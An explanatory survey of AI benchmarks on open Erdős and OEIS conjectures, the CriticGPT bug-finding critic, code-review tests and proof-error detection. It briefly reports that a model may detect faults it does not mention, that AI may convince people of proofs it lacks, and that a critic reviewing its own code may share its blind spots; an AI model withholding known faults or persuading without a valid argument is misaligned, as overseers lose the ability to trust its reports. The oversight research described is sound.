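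Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He picked 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems, choosing those he considered most interesting and difficult. A person's solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture and a proof checker accepts the proof. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no human help.

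A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so a model can help find a celebrated counterexample and still resolve nothing on a list of comparable difficulty.

Astra's two successes were a proof and a disproof. The disproof answers a question about graph colouring. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match, and a graph is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that you can make any part with *n* vertices bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges, where f grows very slowly. They suspected that such a graph could still have an infinite chromatic number, however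 slowly f grows.

To refute this, Astra had to supply a function f for which no such graph exists. It proved that for some f that grows without limit, three colours are always enough. Adamczewski and Bloom count this as a disproof by counterexample. This is formally correct, but the counterexample is a function, and showing that it works requires a theorem about every graph. So a refutation can require the kind of general argument that people associate with proofs.

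Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts it resolved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (the graph colouring question) | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
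| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before 2026, the best construction reduced it to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof shows that the fraction can be arbitrarily small if *n* is large enough, but doesn't establish how large *n* must be. The first success on this problem came during the benchmark run, but it cost $405, which was over budget, so it doesn't count towards the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom had set the budget using a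 cheaper model's prices.

All of these attempts together cost more than $220,000, against about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and most of the money went on attempts that failed. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, it attempted 56 between two and five times, for 172 attempts in total. Some problems are resolved on every attempt and a few on some attempts, but for most of the list, trying again has so far achieved nothing. The 3% score therefore doesn't mean that every problem has a 3% chance of being resolved on each attempt.

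### Success rates on obscure problems

Models score much higher on conjectures that few people have worked on. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested them on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, to which anyone can submit sequences and guesses about them. A team led by George Tsoukalas had prepared the list, using Google's Gemini to choose conjectures that were interesting but not famous and translate them into Lean.

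With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. The average cost of a success was between $6 and $10. Tsoukalas and colleagues had reported 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, their much more elaborate system, at a similar cost per success. It used a Gemini model from February 2026, two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison doesn't show that simple agents are better.

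On a random subset of 100 OEIS conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 scored 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Both scored zero on the Erdős list with a larger budget, so the difference must come mostly from the problems. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the OEIS conjectures, and for 47% of them the sequence's entry has no links or references.

One refuted conjecture, by Sun, concerns the remainders when the numbers 2ᵏ − k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are divided by a given *n*. Sun conjectured that every possible remainder appears before k reaches 2pₙ − 2, where pₙ is the *n*th prime. This is false at *n* = 550,172, because the remainder 63,945 doesn't appear for any k below 17,135,927, and Sun's limit is at most 17,135,926. Tests of small values of *n* would not have revealed the failure. Claude could establish it with a long computation and an argument that the computation was correct.

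Other refutations needed no search. Bryle Morga considered a sequence in which each step multiplies the current value by the next whole number and then optionally deletes zeros from the result. Morga conjectured that the smallest possible values never exceed some fixed limit. But multiplying by 99…9 (with k nines) always gives a number whose digits add up to at least 9k, and deleting zeros doesn't change that sum. The smallest possible values therefore have no fixed limit.

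With each tenfold increase in spending, the models resolved roughly ten percentage points more of the conjectures. Giving them 476,000 mathematics papers to search made no difference, and neither did using a more sophisticated agent with subagents and a persistent memory.

Two large Google DeepMind trials on Erdős problems had lower success rates. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team reported in January 2026 using Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that their agent had resolved 9 of 353 statements, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine came from only seven problems, because the list included separate parts and variants. They consider four of the seven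 unambiguously resolved.

### How many of the answers were refutations

Only disproofs count as refutations, so scores that combine them with proofs need splitting. On the Erdős list, 1 of the 2 results in the benchmark run was a disproof, as were 2 of the 5 over all attempts. In the 353-statement trial, Adamczewski and Bloom identify two of the nine results as disproofs and one as a proof, without giving the direction of the other six. On the 100-conjecture subset of *OEIS Open*, the resolved conjectures divided roughly evenly between proofs and disproofs. Of the 24 most expensive successes across Claude Fable 5's run on the subset and Claude Opus 4.8's on the full list, only 7 were disproofs.

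The largest count comes from Jin and colleagues, who went through all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Of these, 1,712 disclosed that AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. Those 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. The records include 329 claimed proofs and 181 claimed refutations, so refutations make up 35% of the claimed resolutions. Another 93 records claimed partial progress, 103 left the problem open, and 11 were unclear.

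This catalogue records what people claim, as Jin and colleagues make clear. A language model filled it in from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics. The 50 oldest problems in it suggest that the totals are rough. Two of them are the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which mathematicians proved in the last century, so those papers may only have translated known proofs into a formal language. The sum-product conjecture is listed as refuted twice, from two different papers. The conjecture is that, for any set of numbers, either the sums or the products of its members must be numerous. The refutation covers real numbers, and Quanta Magazine reports that the original version, for whole numbers, remains open.

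Even an accurate split between proofs and refutations would be hard to interpret, because it depends on which way people had guessed. If Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi had guessed that three colours suffice when f grows slowly enough, Astra's theorem would have counted as a proof.

These figures also can't give recall, the share of false conjectures that a model refutes, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures are false. Astra has refuted 2 of the 68 hard Erdős conjectures, which is all of the false ones if only 2 are false, but leaves 28 unrefuted if 30 are. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a conjecture on the hard list is true. It is somewhat stronger evidence on the OEIS list, because models refute a fair share of the conjectures there.

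### What the successes leave out

Some apparent discoveries turn out to have been made before. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a solution to Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved before any person had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto as saying this had happened to him once before. Ten days later the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

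DeepMind's January trial suggests that such cases are common, since nine of its thirteen answers were already in the literature. A forgotten counterexample is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a claim is false. But finding one shows that a model is good at searching or remembering rather than at inventing counterexamples, and a newly proposed method has no forgotten literature to search.

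The wording of the prompt can also matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were, which Barreto called "gaslighting". This is an anecdote about one model, since surpassed by others, and nobody seems to have tested the effect systematically. But it fits the earlier finding that a small model's verdict on a theorem changes with the wording of the question. If the effect is more general, some of the failures in these trials are partly due to how hard the prompt made the problem sound.

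Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, that people still have to judge whether an accepted result is new. People must also check that the formal statement matches the intended one, as the earlier example of the number 523 showed. Adamczewski used the OEIS translations as they were and expects that some are wrong. One of the successes relied on a wrong translation. Neil Sloane had conjectured that a sequence matches another one, which appears in a figure in somebody else's paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the "proof" took one line and cost $3.

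Sometimes the original claim is ambiguous. Part of Problem 741 in the 353-statement trial concerns the density of a set of numbers, and density has more than one definition. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent refuted the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while it is still open under a third. Similarly, a builder who describes a method in words can say that the breaker attacked the wrong reading. With informal arguments, there may be no precise list of readings to check.

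The trials with Lean also don't show how often a model would have been wrong without it. In 66 of Astra's 68 benchmark attempts, the budget ran out before the checker had accepted anything. Some of those attempts may have contained a correct argument that Astra couldn't formalise, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that the scores could understate mathematical ability for this reason. Others may have contained a false proof that, without Lean, a person would have had to read. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so they don't measure precision.

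Outside such trials, people have to read the arguments or decline to. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he now sees many papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated, checked and wrote up the proof, and which no human has read or will read. Wood expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are ready for that.

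## Experiments with critic models that look for bugs in code

In the trials on open conjectures, Lean rejected false arguments before anyone had to read them. A critic model describes faults in words, and its comments on ordinary code are rarely checked automatically, so a person has to work out whether each fault is real.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to train AI systems that help people evaluate AI. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques that same year, and found signs that a model may detect faults it does not mention. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They chose code partly because OpenAI hoped to build an AI assistant for alignment research, and that assistant would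 have to write a lot of code.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

CriticGPT receives a question and an answer containing code, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the folder check was insecure. It also criticised the function for only being able to read files, although the task didn't ask for anything more.

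The simplest way to train such a critic would be to collect critiques of ordinary answers and ask people which ones are best. McAleese and colleagues tried this and it worked poorly. Many answers contain no serious bug, raters often disagree about which critique is better, and a rater may not notice a bug that every critique has missed. So they paid contractors to insert bugs, and trained the critic in four steps:

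1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also checks the bug against an existing critic, and is supposed to keep it only if at least one of three critiques misses it.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates whether each critique mentions the inserted bug, misses anything else serious, includes nitpicks or invented problems, and is good overall.
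3. The researchers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the critic so that its critiques get higher scores from the reward model.

Inserting a bug makes the ratings more consistent because every rater knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, although GPT-4 made that comparison instead of human raters. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that a larger model without this training would need 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs.

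The reward model learns what contractors rate highly, which does not always match what is true. If a false objection convinces the contractors, training will encourage the critic to make similar objections.

### Trading missed bugs for false ones

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments were more likely to mention the actual bug, but also more likely to mention bugs that didn't exist. With training alone, the critic made fewer false objections than ChatGPT, but it could also be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs. They therefore added a search at run time to adjust the balance between thoroughness and false objections without retraining the model.

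The search forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some of the code, and samples four versions of what follows. The reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four ways, and the process repeats until there have been four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, so there are 28 to choose from. The program selects the critique with the highest value of

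reward model's score + *m* × number of passages quoted,

where *m* is a number that the researchers set.

In an invented example, one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. If each comment adds *m* to the score and *m* is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If *m* is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. Raising *m* therefore finds more of the real bugs but also produces more false objections. In the main experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a setting that gave about four comments per critique. They didn't know which setting would most improve ChatGPT's training, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each one.

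### What CriticGPT found

The human reviewers were contractors who had helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred it more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

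McAleese and colleagues think people working alone did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also didn't know the relevant Python libraries. These were ordinary paid reviewers, and the researchers expect that some people could have beaten the models.

The 63% figure measures how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, so it doesn't show what share of its objections are valid (precision) or what share of the bugs it finds (recall). Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques even though they contained far more nitpicks and invented bugs. That preference may be reasonable if finding one more serious bug is worth a few false alarms.

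In another experiment, human reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false objections, though still more than unaided people. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, which is no better than the result for CriticGPT alone. The reviewers helped mostly by removing false objections. To do that, they have to recognise them, which is easier with code that they can run than with an argument about a future AI system.

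CriticGPT also reviewed a large sample of ChatGPT's training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Human raters had evidently missed real problems. About three in four of CriticGPT's reports revealed no serious problem, though some may have identified minor ones.

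In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report that critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to a difficult programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed its tests and one that failed, without running any code. This is the study's most direct measure of whether critiques improve people's judgement, because the tests determine which solution is correct. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the critic, because it wrote a single critique without the search, while the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions that were hard to tell apart. Still, the result fits the later finding that models struggled to break subtly wrong contest programs.

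The researchers also looked again at whether models detect faults that they don't report. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. If critics were failing to report faults that a model had detected, a good classifier should do better than a critic. But in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was therefore a poor measure of what the model could detect, so the experiment didn't settle the question.

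### Are inserted bugs easier than natural ones?

Inserted bugs are convenient because the experimenter knows what they are, but they can be unrealistically easy to find. A program that inserts bugs usually makes one small, familiar change to a short piece of code, such as removing a check for missing data. A natural bug may depend on several files, or on a requirement that nobody wrote down.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), the best of five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.847 on 100 inserted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real changes. Differences other than who made the bug probably explain much of this gap. The typical change containing an inserted bug was 5 lines long, while the typical real change was 117. The answer key for the real changes is also doubtful. It was generated automatically from developers' repairs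 and counted removed or altered code as the location of a bug, even though the repairs included reformatting and other unrelated edits. A model could therefore lose marks for not flagging correct code.

In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, the inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones. Contractors had designed the inserted bugs to get past a critic, whereas people had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. A test that uses natural bugs can therefore still be unrealistic, because it leaves out the bugs nobody has noticed, which are the ones people most need a critic to find.

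McAleese and colleagues found that training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A critic of alignment proposals trained on deliberately weakened proposals might likewise become good at finding the flaws that people think of inserting but miss others.

### Tests on real projects

More recent tests use naturally occurring bugs from the history of software projects. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others review before it joins the main code. After someone fixes a bug, researchers can trace the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them and ask a model to review that pull request as if it were new.

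Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 tasks this way from 98 open-source projects. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it afterwards. The model being tested gets a copy of the project with all later history removed, and nobody tells it there is a bug. Three language models then judge whether any of the tested model's comments describes the known bug.

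In its first five comments, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall.

Part of this improvement came from making more comments per review, about six for Opus 5 compared with a little over two for Opus 4.6. If only the first comment counts, the average rises from 36% to 42%, a gain of 6 points instead of 24. This understates the progress somewhat, because the models put the most severe problem first, and that may be a real bug other than the known one. The benchmark measures recall and doesn't check the remaining comments, so Opus 5 could have made five false objections for every valid one without lowering its score.

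Chenyang Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone catch 50%. Both numbers depend on the test's design, because half of the bugs are, by definition, ones that people caught. Opus 5 finds 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The 64.2% is the useful part of this result because it shows that the model often finds bugs that human reviewers missed.

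Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from private company code. In the public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. This difference accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. The models also can't have seen the private code in training, so some of their success on the public projects may come from having seen those projects before. Either factor would also make a breaker worse at criticising a new proposal.

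The models mostly read and searched the code. Even Opus 5 ran the code in only 9.7% of its turns, so it probably made many objections without a test that demonstrated the fault. Some reviews failed because the model relied on a misleading description of the change.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 174 known bugs from Python projects. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found about a third of them, even after revising their own reviews. These models are older, and they saw only the code change and could not run code. GPT-5-mini, which was included in both tests, found 33.7% of the bugs here and, in the Microsoft test, 33.4% of those that human reviewers had missed. Newer models therefore probably explain much of the difference between the headline results.

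Pereira and colleagues measured the share of known bugs each system found and, unlike Chenyang Yang and colleagues, the share of all its comments that were useful. Both measures were needed to tell three of the systems apart. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on useful comments, at 78.0%, but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. GPT-5-mini found about as many bugs as GPT-5.2, but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

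However, a comment classed as useful is not necessarily valid, because the category includes suggestions about style and the judging models were told to reject a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. People also find the distinction hard. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments, the agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

To get closer to true precision and recall, Kumar and colleagues ran two models on an outside benchmark of 50 real pull requests with a human-compiled list of 136 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 41.2% of the problems, and 32.6% of its comments matched one on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model, found 22.1%, and 35.3% of its comments matched. Sonnet made fewer comments, which reduced its recall to just over half of Haiku's but barely improved its precision. The list may be incomplete, so the real precision could be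 higher. These are small or superseded models, and one of the three researchers works for a company with its own review tool.

A critic's setup, as well as the choice of model, can shift this balance. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. Adding OpenAI's security-review software lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it abstained more often, while adding Anthropic's raised recall by 7.7 points at a higher cost. Abstaining may have prevented some false alarms, which recall does not measure.

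Every change in these benchmarks is known to contain a fault, except in *Sphinx* (2026), where 250 of the 2,500 changes are clean and the right response to them is "No comment".

### When is a comment worth making?

Companies that sell review tools tend to care more about precision, because developers stop reading a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI made this choice for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, and aimed for comments with a high value of

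*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm.

Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose a correct comment saves 120 minutes of work and a false alarm wastes 20 minutes on top of the checking. If checking takes 10 minutes, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 21%. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 57%. The same precision can therefore be high enough for code but too low for work that takes longer to check.

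The balance between missed mistakes and false alarms also depends on who receives the comments. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive automated checks when training a model to write code, because a missed mistake is worse there than a false alarm.

Precision and recall can improve together. When OpenAI let GPT-5 look through the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the result makes sense because a critic that can test a suspected bug can rule out false alarms before reporting them.

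### What developers do with the comments

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Use on this scale also provides evidence of how often developers act on the critic's comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

Independent studies of AI code review have measured different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and counted how often people marked a discussion as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether projects had adopted suggestions that included replacement code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined simpler tools that run automatically on GitHub.

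| Source | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (developer's own figure) | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopts the suggested code | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | The code changes after the comment | 2.6% for one tool, code-review-gpt |

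The wide range is partly due to the different definitions. None of these percentages is a measure of precision.

Copilot's higher rate of resolution doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs, because only 18% of its resolved comments concerned faults in what the program does. Another 20% were about documentation. For Codex and Cursor, the share about faults was 88% or more. Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers were most likely to resolve a comment if it came with a ready-made code change, so resolution depends on how easy a comment is to act on as well as whether it is correct.

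Even when a comment alleges a bug, following the advice may be quicker than checking whether it is right, and a harmless edit made in response to a false objection counts as a success. OpenAI's engineers often used Codex to make the changes. When they did, the company's model may have both raised the objection and acted on it.

Marking a discussion as resolved is weaker evidence still. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that accepts −3 as a quantity when it should accept only positive numbers. The programmer reformats the code, so GitHub shows the reviewer's comment as outdated, but the program still accepts −3. The next version rejects −3 but accepts 0. A later version rejects both, and then an edit elsewhere in the program makes it accept 0 again. Someone who tests only −3, the reviewer's original example,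 would think the problem was solved while the program still accepted 0, and would not notice when the fault returned. A breaker faces the same difficulty whenever the builder repairs a proposal, because the repair may deal with the counterexample and leave the underlying fault. Most tests of code review stop after one round, but *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) provides 2,269 tasks that follow faults through several rounds.

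Unresolved comments are also poor evidence of false objections. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and put the suggestion off until later in another 25. Developers called the comment wrong in 67 cases, and in 112 they explained that the code was meant to be that way. This last group shows what a critic misses when it is given the code but not the reasons behind it. These counts cover only comments that received a reply, and more than 90% of the unresolved comments did not.

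Records of which comments people acted on can't be used to measure recall either, because they don't include the bugs that the critic missed. Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer of OpenAI's code changes now need a later bug fix, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures. They warn that teams could come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

OpenAI compared how its Codex reviewer performs on code written by Codex and on code written by people. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, against 53% for comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues regard this as similar performance. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code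 when it had less compute. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles, and a test that uses only bugs found by people can't measure how large those are.

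## Tests of finding errors in proofs and scientific papers

Reviewers cannot check a proof written in ordinary language by running it, as they can with code. Testers therefore use arguments in which experts or their authors have already found errors, and see whether a model finds the same ones. This task is closer to criticising an alignment proposal than most code review is, because the model has to follow an argument.

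### Locating the wrong step in a proof

In the standard task, which *FaithSieve* (2026) defines formally, a model reads a problem and a proof divided into numbered steps, then answers "correct" or gives the number of the first wrong step. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the model correctly classifies as valid or invalid, while exact accuracy also requires the right step. If the first mistake is in step 4 and the model answers step 6, its answer counts towards binary accuracy but not exact accuracy.

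Answer keys for hard proofs take a lot of work to produce. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled every step of 200 proofs that leading models had written for recent competition problems. Producing the benchmark took more than 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per proof. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built for checking mathematical steps, scored 37.3 at finding errors on this benchmark, compared with 78.3 on an older one, ProcessBench.

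The first wrong step in a proof may be a harmless slip, with the serious mistake coming later. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read 888 model-written proofs to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. The problems given to the models come mostly from undergraduate courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams.

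The model being tested decides whether each proof is valid and explains why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares the explanation with the expert's. Its comparisons agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
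| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it rejected. Such a rejection would do little to help a builder repair a proposal.

These rates determine each model's precision and recall for a given mix of proofs. Given 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 would reject about 94, 55 of them for the right reason, which gives a recall of 55% and a precision of 58%. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject only about 42, 35 of them for the right reason, which gives a recall of 35% and a precision of 84%. If only 20 of the 200 proofs were invalid, precision would drop to about 21% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.8. Which model is the better critic therefore depends partly on how many of the proofs are valid.

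These proofs were harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. They found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and that in 94 of these cases it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. This is a failure to judge centrality, that is, whether a real omission matters to the proof.

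GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs. It missed a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, in 74 of them and a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, in 25. It missed these structural errors even though it rarely made them in its own proofs. In a separate test of proof writing, they accounted for only 2 of its 94 failed attempts.

Still, proving and checking are related. Eleven models were tested on both skills with the same 31 problems. Those better at proving were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49).

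Models do better on competition proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used three models to grade solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and people then reviewed the grades. GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0%, the same as the final human score. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. The agreement with people may be slightly inflated because the reviewers started from the automated grades.

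### Training a checker and dividing up the proof

Kong and colleagues also trained a checker from a 35-billion-parameter open model, using about 2,000 expert annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, the checker rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones when training rewarded it for matching the expert's reasons, and 67.3% when training rewarded only correct verdicts.

Adding more expert-labelled proofs made the checker too likely to reject proofs, because most of the added ones were invalid. It then rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. The researchers corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs and adding the repaired versions as valid examples. They also ran the checker eight times on each proof and accepted it only if all eight runs did.

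The finished checker rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5. Its advantage was mostly in accepting valid proofs. It was trained on annotations of the same kind as the answer key, so it may partly have learned how strict these experts are. The comparison also covers only the verdicts, not whether the reasons for them were right.

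Another approach is to restructure proofs before checking them. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a set of small modules in ordinary language, each containing its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checked each module separately, assuming the results that module relied on were correct, and a final step identified which of the reported problems were serious.

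In one example, a proof shows that a set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*, then later assumes that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. This doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof but easy to see when the earlier result is shown next to the step that misuses it.

Barkallah and colleagues tested this method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, one run found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. When GPT-5.5 read the original proofs instead, it found 54% with a precision of 76%. These are high scores for such difficult proofs, but the gap between the methods is only about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the answer key from the referees' reports and judged which objections matched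 it, so any misreadings could have affected all three stages. The researchers excluded proofs on which the referees disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Splitting a proof into steps helps less when a step relies on a false claim that the model doesn't recognise as false. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which uses 21 expert-checked proofs, describes flawed proofs that have a rigorous-looking structure but contain unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics. An argument about future AI systems could have the same problem if every step follows from a premise that nobody has examined.

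### False theorems presented as true

Asking a model to check a proof hints that the proof may contain errors. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) removes that hint by asking models to prove false statements. It starts with problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini used the official or verified solutions to turn these into false but plausible versions, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined or discarded them, leaving 504 problems.

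One original problem is to find every function on very large whole numbers that satisfies a certain equation. In the altered version, the model is told to show that a nonzero function satisfies it, although none does. In other problems, the model is told to prove that a wrong numerical answer is right, or that a player in a losing position has a winning strategy.

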